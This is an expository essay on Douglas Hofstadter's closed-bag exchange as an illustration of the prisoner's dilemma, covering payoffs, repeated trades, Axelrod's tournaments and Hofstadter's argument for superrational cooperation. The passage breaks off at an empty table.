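# Hofstadter's Closed-Bag Exchange and the Prisoner's Dilemma

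## The story of the two bags

The closed-bag exchange is a story about two people who agree to trade once, in secret, by leaving bags for each other to collect. Either can cheat by leaving an empty bag. The story illustrates the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) used the story in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* to introduce the problem to readers of *Scientific American*. He told it before telling the better-known story of two prisoners that gave the problem its name.

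The reader plays a buyer who has a great deal of one thing, such as money, and wants some of another, such as stamps or diamonds. The buyer knows of only one dealer, and the two agree on a trade that satisfies both. The trade must take place in secret, for a reason Hofstadter leaves open, so each will leave a bag at one place in a forest and pick up the other's bag at another. Both know that they will never meet or have any further dealings.

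The terms "buyer" and "dealer" are loose, since each person gives something up and wants something in return. The puzzle would be the same without money, for example if they swapped stamps for groceries.

Each fears finding an empty bag at the pick-up place. Each is also tempted to leave one, because although two full bags would satisfy everyone, "getting something for nothing is even more satisfying", as Hofstadter puts it. The buyer therefore considers the two things the dealer might do. If the dealer leaves a full bag, she does better by leaving an empty one than by swapping honestly, since she gets all she wanted and gives away nothing. If the dealer leaves an empty bag, leaving an empty one gains her nothing but lets her keep her money, whereas leaving a full one would mean paying for nothing. An empty bag is better for her in both cases, so she leaves one.

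The dealer reasons the same way. If the buyer's bag is full, he will have her money and his diamonds too; if it is empty, he will at least still have the diamonds. So he also leaves an empty bag. Each of them walks into the forest, picks up an empty bag and goes home with what they had that morning, although they could have exchanged full bags and both would have preferred that.

Game theorists say that a trader who leaves a full bag *cooperates* and one who leaves an empty bag *defects*. The buyer's reasoning is a dominance argument: she should defect because defecting leaves her better off whatever the dealer does. She does not need to know the dealer's character or what the dealer wants. A buyer who trusts the dealer leaves an empty bag to gain more, and one who suspects the dealer does so to avoid a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry,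 the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs, although standard game theory assumes more, including that each player is rational and knows that the other is.

That makes the conclusion hard to refute, but Hofstadter could not accept it. In his June column he argued for leaving a full bag, using an idea he called superrationality.

### The prisoners

The puzzle is older than either story. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took up game theory because it might apply to nuclear strategy. Flood and Dresher's own interest seems to have been technical. John Nash had introduced the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Two empty bags are an equilibrium, since a trader who switched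 to a full bag would give away its contents for nothing. Some held that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions. Flood and Dresher apparently thought they had found a counterexample, a game whose only equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome.

The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain Flood and Dresher's idea to psychologists at Stanford. Hofstadter credits him with naming the problem and writing the first article on it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that Tucker was really discussing the work of his graduate student Nash. A paper Nash published in 1950 does contain a game with this structure, as the second of six examples.

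In Hofstadter's version of the prison story, two people have committed a crime together and are awaiting trial in separate cells, with no way to communicate. Neither has any feelings for the other, good or bad. The prosecutor makes each the same offer and tells each that the other has heard it too. He has enough circumstantial evidence to convict them both, so if both claim innocence, each will get two years. If only one confesses and so helps to convict the other, the confessor goes free and the other gets five years. If both confess, each gets four.

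| | Second prisoner claims innocence | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner claims innocence** | 2 years each | First: 5 years; second: none |
| **First prisoner confesses** | First: none; second: 5 years | 4 years each |

Claiming innocence is like leaving a full bag, and confessing is like leaving an empty one, so the buyer's reasoning also applies to each prisoner. If the other prisoner claims innocence, confessing means freedom instead of two years in prison. If the other prisoner confesses, confessing means four years instead of five. Both therefore confess and serve four years each, instead of the two they would have served if both had claimed innocence.

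The prison sentences differ from one telling to the next. In the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* article, two silent prisoners serve six months each, two who betray each other serve two years each, and a prisoner who stays silent while the other talks serves ten years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives no figures, only "serious time", early parole and "token sentences". All three versions rank the outcomes in the same order, and the dominance argument depends only on that order.

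### Why Hofstadter began with the trade

Hofstadter says he starts with the bags because the version with prisoners is "a little less clear to the uninitiated, in my experience". He relies on his experience of explaining the problem to people and cites no test. A proper test would present the same game to two groups of newcomers, as a trade to one and as a plea bargain to the other, and ask them which choice would leave them better off and why. Counting how many people cooperate under each description would not be enough, because a person can understand the buyer's argument and still leave a full bag.

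Still, the impression is easy to believe. To follow the prison story, a newcomer has to remember four sentence lengths and that smaller numbers are better. The trade needs no numbers, since everyone already knows that a free diamond is better than a paid-for one, and that getting no diamond is better than getting no diamond and losing the money too. The vocabulary of the prison story is also more confusing. "Cooperating" means refusing to help the prosecutor, and "defecting" means helping him. Because Hofstadter's prisoners are guilty, the cooperative move is a lie and the treacherous one is a truthful confession. In the forest, cooperating means keeping one's side of a bargain and defecting means cheating, which is roughly what the words mean elsewhere.

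That last advantage comes with a drawback, because the traders have made an agreement, while Hofstadter's prisoners have promised each other nothing. A reader who feels that the buyer ought to leave a full bag may be objecting morally to the broken promise, without having a view on whether the dominance argument is sound. The bags probably make the structure of the problem easier to see, but they can also lead readers to answer a different question from the one Hofstadter was asking.

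A trade can be a prisoner's dilemma even when there is no agreement to break. In a separate example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each can either keep their cap or give it to the other. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own, so both keep the cap they like less. The encyclopedia concludes that any market meant to let people make mutually beneficial exchanges has to overcome or avoid this dilemma. A shop counter avoids it because the customer and the shopkeeper can each see what the other is handing over.

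### The version in which the traders meet

Many readers will know the bags from a shorter version called "closed bag exchange". The New World Encyclopedia's article, adapted from Wikipedia's, presents it as one of Hofstadter's examples. Two people meet and exchange closed bags, on the understanding that one holds money and the other holds a purchase. Either person can honour the deal or hand over an empty bag.

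Hofstadter stipulates that the traders never meet, and he sets the exchange at two separate places in a forest to make this possible. The short version omits this, as well as the single dealer, the secrecy and the shared knowledge that there will be no later dealings. The dominance argument still holds without these details, provided that neither trader looks inside a bag until both have parted, but the reader now has to supply that condition. Two people standing face to face can ask to see the goods and may recognise each other next week, neither of which can happen in the forest.

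The name probably belongs to the short version too. In a postscript, Hofstadter calls his story the "dealer-and-buyer scenario". "Closed" would also be an odd choice for him, since a bag has to be closed only if the other party is there to look into it.

The New World Encyclopedia adds a conclusion that Hofstadter does not draw from the story. It argues that since defection is always the best course, rational agents will never play, and the closed-bag exchange will be a "missing market due to adverse selection". The claim that they will never play has some merit if the traders can stay at home, although Hofstadter's traders have already arranged their swap and choose only what to put in the bag. Hofstadter remarks that in a monthly version of the trade, two empty bags mean "a vain trip out to the forest" for each side, so staying at home is slightly better than exchanging empty bags. The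 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses games with such an option, where opting out pays more than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation. A rational player then takes part only if she expects the other to cooperate. A buyer who believes that the dealer will follow the dominance argument expects an empty bag, so she stays at home.

However, this game differs from Hofstadter's because the buyer can stay at home. Bringing an empty bag is still her best choice if the dealer brings a full one, but if the dealer's bag is empty, she does better to stay at home and avoid the walk. The claim that defection is always best therefore applies to Hofstadter's game and the claim that nobody will play applies to this one, but the encyclopedia treats them as claims about the same game.

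Both traders in the forest know what each has promised and is able to deliver, but nothing makes either of them deliver it. "Adverse selection" is the wrong term for this problem. Economists use it for markets in which one side knows something relevant that the other does not, as when sellers know which used cars are bad and buyers' caution drives the good cars out.

Hofstadter's wording, as quoted above, comes from *Metamagical Themas*, the 1985 collection in which he reprinted the column. Scientific American's *Douglas R. Hofstadter* page lists the May 1983 column under a different title, "Computer tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest how cooperation evolves". Most of the column concerns tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held between computer programs playing the game repeatedly, and the bags serve as an introduction. The book's text must differ from the magazine's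 in at least one place, because it gives the year Axelrod's own book appeared as 1984, which was after the column ran. In the collection, the chapter comes directly before the June column, "Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery".

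## Why the trade is a prisoner's dilemma, and when it stops being one

The buyer's argument for leaving an empty bag depends only on how she ranks the outcomes. Hofstadter also gives each outcome points to show how satisfied each trader is with it. If both bags are full, each trader gets 2 points, and if both are empty, each gets 0. If only one bag is full, the trader who left it loses 1 point and the cheat gets 4.

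| | Dealer leaves a full bag | Dealer leaves an empty bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer leaves a full bag** | 2 each | Buyer: −1; dealer: 4 |
| **Buyer leaves an empty bag** | Buyer: 4; dealer: −1 | 0 each |

Game theorists have a letter for each of a player's four payoffs. T is the temptation, which a player gets by defecting alone. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating alone. In the bag exchange T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Hofstadter counts a game as a prisoner's dilemma if it meets two conditions:

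- T > R > P > S
- (T + S) / 2 < R

In the first condition, T > R and P > S make an empty bag the better choice whatever the other trader does, and R > P makes two empty bags worse for both traders than two full ones. The condition on the average matters mainly when the same people trade repeatedly. It ensures that they cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other, which here would earn each of them an average of 1.5 points per trade, compared with 2 for honest swaps.

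The average also matters somewhat in a single trade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose cheating an honest trader were worth 10 points instead of 4. If both traders tossed a coin to decide whether to leave a full or an empty bag, each would expect 2.75 points, so exchanging two full bags would no longer be the best they could do.

The prison story meets the same conditions if each year in prison counts as −1. Adding 4 to each of the prisoners' payoffs gives the payoffs for the bags, and adding 5 gives the version that Hofstadter, following Axelrod, treats as standard.

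| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoners** | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| **Bags (prisoners + 4)** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Standard version (prisoners + 5)** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't affect a player's choice, which depends only on the differences between payoffs. In all three versions, defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other defects. The walk into the forest doesn't affect the choice either, because each trader makes it whatever the bags contain, so it lowers all four payoffs by the same amount.

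### Where the payoffs come from

We can also work out the payoffs from the trade itself. Suppose a full bag is worth b to the person who receives it and c to the person who gives it up. For the buyer, b is what the diamonds are worth to her and c is what her money is worth to her. An honest swap gives her R = b − c. Cheating an honest dealer gives her T = b, being cheated gives her S = −c, and two empty bags give her P = 0. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* uses the same payoffs in an example where John and Bill each produce a blood factor that the other lacks, and each chooses whether to donate.

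With these payoffs, leaving an empty bag always saves the buyer exactly c, so T + S = R + P = b − c. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls this "equal gains from switching", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the equation as the distinguishing feature of an exchange game.

Hofstadter's numbers do not satisfy T + S = R + P, because T + S is 3 and R + P is 2. An honest trader who finds an empty bag loses 1 point, so c should be 1. An honest swap is worth 2, so b should be 3, and getting a full bag for an empty one should also be worth 3. Hofstadter makes it 4, adding a point to the value of the diamonds "because it is so pleasurable to get something for nothing".

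Hofstadter may have come up with that explanation after choosing the number. The standard payoffs and the prison payoffs have the same gap of one point, although the prison payoffs are just years in prison. He may simply have subtracted 1 from the standard payoffs so that two empty bags would be worth nothing, which gave him the 4.

The trade is still a prisoner's dilemma without the extra point for the pleasure of cheating. With b = 3 and c = 1, T falls to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, so the ranking is 3, 2, 0, −1. The buyer still gains a point by leaving an empty bag, whatever the dealer does, and taking turns to cheat would bring each trader an average of 1 point, compared with 2 for trading honestly. If the pleasure of cheating were worth 2 points or more, taking turns to cheat would be at least as good as trading honestly, which would break one of Hofstadter's conditions.

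The dilemma requires b to be greater than c. If they are equal, as when two people agree to swap one hundred-dollar bill for another, R and P are both 0. Each person still does better by leaving an empty bag, but two empty bags are no worse than two full ones. The cost c must also be above zero, because a buyer who did not mind parting with her money would gain nothing by keeping it. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* also includes this requirement.

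The values of b and c can differ between the two traders. The buyer may be desperate for diamonds while the dealer only slightly prefers the money. The dominance argument doesn't depend on comparing one trader's payoffs with the other's, so each trader only needs to prefer what the other is offering to what they would give up.

The swap of caps fits the formula if the values of two caps add up. Suppose Bill values his blue cap at c and Rose's red one at b. He ends up with b if they swap, b + c if he gets hers and keeps his own, c if both keep their caps, and 0 if he gives his away for nothing. Subtracting c from each of these gives the payoffs for the bags. However, Bill can wear only one cap at a time, so a second may add little. If the red cap is worth 3, the blue cap 1 and the pair only 3.5, then T + S is 3.5 and R + P is 4, which is the opposite direction from Hofstadter's gap. The bargain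 is still a prisoner's dilemma, because two caps are still worth more than one.

### Changing the conditions

Hofstadter's forest lacks most of the things that make ordinary trade work. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that people have found ways to resolve the dilemma, but that each adds something that changes the problem, and that many situations do not allow them. Some remedies change only the payoffs, while others change what the traders can do or what they know when they choose. In the examples below, b is 3 and c is 1.

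If both traders can inspect the bags before they swap, each can refuse to exchange a full bag for an empty one, so a cheat gains nothing. The only possible results are an honest swap, worth 2, and no trade, worth 0. Bringing a full bag is never worse than bringing an empty one, and it is better if the other trader's bag is full.

Knowing the other trader's intentions is less useful than seeing the goods. The philosopher David Gauthier calls people "transparent" if others can read their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a transparent player to carry out an intention if the player would do better by ignoring it. The dealer might sincerely plan to leave the diamonds and then change his mind on the way to the forest.

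Having one side deliver first changes the game but not its outcome. Suppose the dealer collects the buyer's bag before he leaves his own. If it is full, he gets 3 points by keeping his diamonds and 2 by handing them over. If it is empty, he gets 0 by keeping them and loses 1 by handing them over. He leaves an empty bag either way, and the buyer, who can foresee this, leaves one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same reasoning in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because the one who helped first could not count on help in return, and both lose their harvests.

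The buyer's reasoning is weaker here than in the original story, though, because she now has to know something about the dealer. Leaving an empty bag is best only if he would cheat her. If she expects him to repay a full bag with a full one and an empty bag with an empty one, she should leave a full bag and get 2 points instead of 0.

An enforceable contract can change either the payoffs or the available choices. If a court fines anyone who leaves an empty bag, the choices stay the same but the payoffs change. A fine of 2 points reduces T from 3 to 1 and P from 0 to −2, so a full bag is now better whatever the other trader does. Any fine larger than c has this effect. A deposit that a trader forfeits by cheating would work like a fine, and Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, considers such "hostages for performance" among the possible extensions of the repeated game.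 A contract that physically guaranteed delivery would change the game itself by removing the option of leaving an empty bag.

How a dislike of cheating changes the payoffs depends on what exactly the trader dislikes. If guilt always takes 2 points off her payoff for leaving an empty bag, it works like the fine. But if she feels guilty only about cheating someone who was honest, T falls to 1 while P stays at 0. When the dealer feels the same way, each does best to leave a full bag if the other does and an empty one otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part. In this example, the buyer should leave a full bag if she thinks the dealer is more likely than not to leave one.

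If only the buyer has this conscience, the dealer leaves an empty bag whatever she does. If she knows this, she leaves an empty bag too, because she would feel guilty only about cheating an honest trader.

Hofstadter's points stand for satisfaction, so they should already include any guilt a buyer feels about cheating. Axelrod similarly allows a person's self-interest to include concern for someone else. If the buyer's guilt outweighs what she saves by cheating, she is not in a prisoner's dilemma, so she is not a counterexample to the dominance argument. Hofstadter rules this case out by making both traders complete egoists, with no conscience and no goodwill towards each other.

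### A trade every month

Hofstadter himself also describes a repeated version of the trade. The buyer and the dealer each want a regular supply of what the other has, so they agree before the first exchange to trade once a month for life. They still expect never to meet. Neither knows the other's age, so they cannot tell how long the arrangement will last, though it will probably be years.

In any single month, an empty bag still earns more than a full one, but each trader can now respond to what the other did in earlier months. Each needs a strategy, a rule for deciding what to leave based on everything that has happened so far, and no strategy is best against every other. Hofstadter shows this with two kinds of dealer. If the dealer always leaves an empty bag whatever the buyer does, she should always leave one too. If he instead follows what Hofstadter calls Massive Retaliatory Strike,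 he leaves full bags until she cheats and empty ones forever after. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cheating him in the first month earns her 4 points and then nothing, while honest trading earns 2 points a month and is ahead by the third month.

She cannot be sure that there will be a third month. If p is the chance, after each exchange, that there will be another, honest trading is worth 2/(1 − p) points on average. This is more than the 4 points she would get by cheating once if p is above one half. Without Hofstadter's extra point for the pleasure of cheating, p would only have to be above one third, which is c/b. Game theorists call p the "shadow of the future".

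It matters that the traders do not know which exchange will be the last. Suppose they had agreed on exactly twelve. In the twelfth month there are no later trades to protect, so both leave empty bags. Both can foresee this in the eleventh month, so they know that leaving a full bag then will not get them a full one later, and they cheat in that month too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Real people mostly do not behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

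The traders are mortal, so they do know that their trade cannot last more than, say, two hundred years. Some philosophers have argued that any such limit is enough to start the unravelling if both players know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players would need to know much more. They would have to work out the month in which the chance of future trade became too small to justify leaving a full bag, and each would have to expect the other to have done the same. Two traders who do not know each other's age could hardly do this.

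Axelrod held two computer tournaments of this repeated game, with 14 entries in the first and 62 in the second. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist and philosopher Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. A dealer following it would punish an empty bag with one of his own and return to full bags as soon as the buyer did. Tit for Tat never scores more than the program it is playing, but it won because it got so many programs to cooperate with it. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament were never the first to defect.

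These results depended partly on which programs took part. Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), and Tit for Tat won about 63% of the time. When they added 209 other strategies, the best of the original programs came 16th, and it was not Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat also did worse when each move had a 1% chance of being reversed by accident. If two traders followed it and a thief emptied one bag, they would take turns cheating each other each month, averaging 1.5 points instead of 2, until another accident broke the pattern.

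Cooperation also depends on both traders expecting the monthly trade to continue. Hofstadter imagines that after years of honest exchanges, the buyer learns that the dealer is very ill and will probably die within a month or two. The dealer does not suspect that she knows. If she leaves an empty bag now, she gets 4 points instead of 2, and the worst he can do is leave one last empty bag in return. Suppose at most one more exchange can follow this one. If she waits and cheats him then, she gets 2 points now and 4 later if he survives, so cheating him now gives her more points on average if his chance of surviving is below one half.

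If the dealer knew what she had learned, he would have reason to expect an empty bag and to leave one himself. In the original story, both traders know from the start that they will trade only once.

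## How the bags led to superrationality

In the May column, Hofstadter still treats defection as the logical choice. He remarks that the two prisoners would serve half as long if both had been illogical. But in a postscript for the 1985 book, he writes that he "simply could not accept" that a rational player in a one-shot game will always defect. He kept inventing variations on the story while trying to say what was wrong with the argument, and the postscript describes some of them.

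### The garage in Gillette

The variation closest to the bags takes place at a garage. Hofstadter leaves his car for an oil change. When he collects it, he cannot tell whether anyone has touched it, and the mechanics cannot tell whether his cheque will bounce. They are like two people who swap closed bags face to face and cannot look inside until they have parted. Neither side is likely to cheat, because Hofstadter will be back for the next oil change, which makes this a version of the monthly trade.

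Hofstadter then moves the exchange to Gillette, Wyoming, where his car's radiator gives him trouble on a drive across the country. He and the garage's mechanics will probably never deal with each other again. In the crudest sense, it is not in his interest to pay them or in theirs to fix the car, and he thinks there is a decent chance that somebody will try to cheat. Yet he does not write bad cheques, and he asks why not.

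The writer of a cheque may have ordinary reasons to honour it. It carries his name, so the garage could pursue him, and he might feel guilty even if it didn't. But with either reason, he would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. The example shows that people often deal honestly with strangers they will not meet again, but not that an egoist in the forest would have a reason to.

Two more of the variations involve no trade. Late at night, with nobody watching, Hofstadter bumps into a parked car and can either leave a note or drive off. After a guest lecture at a university he is visiting for one day, he can wipe the blackboard or leave it for whoever comes in next morning. The car's owner and the next lecturer have no move to make, so neither case is a prisoner's dilemma between two people. The blackboard case becomes a prisoner's dilemma only with many lecturers, each of whom finds a board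 and leaves a board. If a clean board is worth more than the trouble of wiping one, they are all better off when everyone wipes than when nobody does, but each saves some trouble by not wiping. Here Hofstadter has moved from a bargain between two traders to a choice that many people face separately, as in the experiment in his June column.

The postscript appeared two years after the columns, so it may make Hofstadter's route to superrationality look more direct than it was. The June column supports part of the account, since he says there that his discomfort with the reasoning behind defection led him to set up the experiment. But he doesn't mention the bags, and he restates the dilemma with telegrams. A fictional Platonia Institute writes to the reader and to one other anonymous "leading rational thinker", and each must wire back "cooperate" or "defect". Two cooperators get $3 each and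 two defectors get $1 each. If the answers differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing.

These are the standard payoffs, so the buyer's argument for an empty bag is also an argument for wiring "defect". But the telegram players have promised each other nothing, so a reader can no longer object that defecting breaks a bargain. The reader of the June column also knows that the other player is exceptionally rational, whereas the buyer had no idea how the dealer thinks. Hofstadter's case for cooperating relies on that knowledge.

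### A letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, with *Scientific American* providing the money. He wrote to them by special delivery and asked each to choose a single move, C or D, to play against all nineteen others. He asked them to telephone the day the letter arrived with their answer and a short explanation, and not to consult anyone. He told them to try to win as much money as possible, without caring whether anyone else won more and without planning to share it afterwards.

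If k of the other nineteen players cooperate, a player who cooperates earns 3k dollars. A player who defects earns 5k dollars from the cooperators and 19 − k from the other defectors, for a total of 19 + 4k. Defecting therefore earns 19 + k dollars more than cooperating, whatever the value of k.

| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | – |
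| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 |
| 5 | $12 | $39 |
| 0 | – | $19 |

Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate. Six of the twenty did, earning $15 each, and the other fourteen defected, earning $43 each. If one of the six had defected instead, that person would have earned $39. Yet even the defectors earned $14 less than they would have if all twenty had cooperated.

David Policansky opened his call with "Okay, Hofstadter, give me the $19!" He compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more than the other, and said that nothing else mattered. Axelrod, despite the success of cooperation in his tournaments, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round and defected without qualms. Martin Gardner, the mathematics writer, called it a "horrible dilemma" and defected with regret. He said he would choose D to maximise his money and C to maximise his satisfaction,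 but he could not say which was rational, because every guess about the others led to a guess about their guesses.

Policansky and Gardner both seem to have expected the others to defect too. Nineteen dollars is the payoff when everyone defects, and Gardner said that if he chose D for the money, he would expect others to do the same. They were already assuming that the rest would think much as they did. But they did not take the idea seriously enough to let it change their choice, which is Hofstadter's complaint about his friends generally.

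Hofstadter was not much more pleased with the cooperators. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and that he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter counts both as right answers reached for the wrong reasons. Dennett considered his feelings and Brenner his reputation, so neither chose by the dollar payoffs alone. Chris Morgan decided there was no way to deal with the paradox, so he flipped a coin while on the phone and cooperated based on the result.

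Fourteen defections out of twenty are poor evidence about what Hofstadter later called superrationality, because he hadn't told his friends that everyone would decide by reasoning alone. This was the assumption he most needed, but his letter described them only as very bright, and about equally so. He came to wish he had added a paragraph telling them to disregard morality and guilt, to make the most rational choice they could, and to remember that everyone else had the same instructions. He printed that paragraph for the readers of his column.

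### The argument for cooperating

With that paragraph in place, Hofstadter's argument runs as follows.

1. All the players face the same problem, with the same payoffs and the same information.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if reasoning leads one player to an answer, it leads all of them to that answer.
3. Either everyone will cooperate, then, or everyone will defect.
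4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. Each player prefers $57, so reasoning tells each of them to cooperate.

The buyer's argument for an empty bag holds the dealer's choice fixed, so the buyer compares T with R and P with S. Hofstadter excludes the outcomes in which the players choose differently, which leaves only R and P to compare. For two superrational traders in the forest, the choice is between 2 points each and 0 points each. The value of getting the diamonds for nothing doesn't affect their choice, because neither trader will get them that way.

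The first three steps do not favour cooperation. Someone convinced by the dominance argument can accept them and conclude that all rational players will defect. Hofstadter says that a player who is sure of her reasoning should expect the others to match her whether she plays C or D. The case for C therefore depends on the last two steps, which treat universal cooperation and universal defection as the two results open to each player, although each player controls only one move.

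Hofstadter knows that "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" sounds strange, because it suggests that one person's decision influences what other people decide. To show that it need not, he imagines a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who are both dividing 507 by 13. Both will get 39, and neither influences the other. Before she has finished, the girl can even say that if the answer turns out to be 49, the boy will write 49 too, since she is assuming only that arithmetic works the same way in California.

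Hofstadter distrusts the word "choice". Children do not choose the answer to a division problem but work it out, and he thinks his friends should have worked out whether to answer C or D in the same way. He therefore prefers to say that if reasoning leads him to C, it will lead everyone else there too, since he thinks no differently from them when reasoning rationally.

### Envelopes on the table

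In a postscript to the letter, Hofstadter asked his friends to imagine that the other nineteen had sent in their answers a week earlier. He asked whether they would then play D, and whether they would want to change their answer if they learned, just after giving it, that the others were really deciding that same day.

Hofstadter thinks the timing of the other players' choices makes no difference. Suppose their answers are already lying on the table in sealed envelopes. Any reasoning that is compelling now was just as compelling when the others wrote their answers, so the envelopes contain D's if it points to defecting and C's if it points to cooperating. This is his reply to the argument that a player may as well defect because nothing can change the answers now.

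He returns to the division problem to explain how someone can change her mind without changing what is in the envelopes. A person writes 49, checks her arithmetic, and corrects her answer to 39. She had assumed that the envelopes in front of her were full of 49s, and she now thinks they are full of 39s, though their contents have stayed the same.

The sealed envelope is the June column's closest parallel to a bag already left in the forest. Suppose the dealer left his bag this morning and the buyer is still packing hers. According to the dominance argument, she should keep her money because his bag is already full or empty, whatever she does. Hofstadter argues that a buyer who knows the dealer reasons exactly as she does learns something about his bag by working out what to put in her own. If she concludes that she should leave an empty bag, she should expect to find one. Her choice is evidence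 of what he did, even though it can't change what is in his bag, and Hofstadter thinks she should act on that evidence.

She might still hope that he left a full bag while she leaves an empty one. Hofstadter responds with a story about two music lovers whose tastes are almost identical. Two good concerts fall on the same night. One friend cannot bear to miss the first, but would love a report on the second from Jane because their tastes are so close. But Jane will go to the first concert for the same reasons. If Jane preferred the second, her taste would be different after all, and her report would be worth less. In the same way, Hofstadter says, "Choosing D undermines your reasons for doing so."

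This comparison works only in part. It shows that the buyer can't count on the dealer to think like her and also expect him to act differently. But a report is worth less if it comes from someone with different tastes, while diamonds are worth the same however the dealer thinks. The buyer could therefore profit from cheating him whether or not he thinks like her.

### What makes a group superrational

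The argument requires players to be rational, to count on one another's rationality, to count on the others counting on it, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls reasoners who relate to one another this way *superrational*. He describes the definition as recursive, or self-referring, because superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

A superrational player avoids the endless guessing that defeated Gardner, who imagined that if the others did X he should do Y, that they would foresee this and do Z, and so on. Each step of his reasoning requires one player to act differently from the rest. A superrational player rules that out from the beginning, because everyone is in the same position and will reason to the same conclusion. She only has to ask which move would be better for her if everyone made it.

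Standard game theory makes similar assumptions about the players but predicts that both will defect, because each looks for the best reply to whatever the other does. A superrational player looks instead for the best choice that everyone could make at once. In the book's introduction to these chapters, Hofstadter describes superrational people as "more than just rational" and offers "sane" as a shorter word.

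Because the definition applies to a group, the buyer cannot be superrational by herself. She needs a dealer who reasons as she does and who counts on her to do so. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), the statistician J. V. Howard makes a similar point about an earlier argument for cooperating in a single game, which he attributes to Anatol Rapoport (the author of Tit for Tat) and others. Howard says a player who relies on that argument must recognise that the opponent is also rational and very similar to himself.

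### Leaving it to chance

Morgan's coin shows a gap in the claim that everyone must end up making the same move. Identical reasoning could lead every player to toss a coin, and the coins could land differently. Hofstadter therefore supposes that superrational players might each cooperate with the same probability p, and works out which p is best for them. In a two-player game with the standard payoffs, one player's prospects are as follows.

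| Outcome | Chance | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | p² | 3 |
| Only the other player cooperates | p(1 − p) | 5 |
| Only this player cooperates | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Both defect | (1 − p)² | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This is 1 when p is 0, 2.25 when both players toss a fair coin, and 3 when p is 1. The total rises steadily as p goes from 0 to 1, so cooperating with certainty is best. With the payoffs for the bags, the same calculation gives 3p − p², which rises from 0 to 2.

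Hofstadter says that adding players complicates the sums but doesn't change the answer. The sums for his letter are hardly more complicated, because each friend was playing nineteen separate two-player games. If everyone cooperated with probability p, each could expect 19(1 + 3p − p²) dollars. If everyone had followed Morgan and tossed a coin, each would have expected $42.75, almost exactly what the defectors received.

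Cooperating with certainty is the best policy in these games because they meet both of Hofstadter's conditions, that T > R > P > S and that the average of T and S is less than R. The first condition alone is not enough. In general, a player can expect P + (T + S − 2P)p + (R + P − T − S)p². At p = 1 the slope of this curve is 2R − (T + S), so if the average of T and S is greater than R, the players can gain by cooperating with a probability slightly below 1.

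Suppose again that cheating an honest trader is worth 10 points instead of 4. If both traders leave a full bag with probability p, each can expect 9p − 7p² points, which is highest when p is 9/14. Two superrational traders would therefore each leave an empty bag a little more than a third of the time and expect about 2.9 points, compared with 2 from an honest swap.

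## Whether the argument applies to two strangers

Hofstadter's argument is about players who know that they reason alike. The buyer has never met the dealer, and she knows little about him except that he has diamonds and wants money. Whether the argument helps her depends on how much she can infer about his bag from her own choice, and on whether that inference should affect what she does.

### Two ways to calculate

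Suppose the buyer thinks the dealer's choice is unrelated to hers, so that whichever bag she leaves, the probability that he leaves a full one is q. With the points from the original story, a full bag then earns her an average of 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, and an empty bag earns her 4q. The empty bag is worth 1 + q more, so, as in the dominance argument, it is the better choice however much she trusts him.

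Now suppose she expects him to do much as she does. Let the match probability, p, be the chance that he makes the same choice as she does, given her choice.

| | Dealer matches her (p) | Dealer does the opposite (1 − p) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
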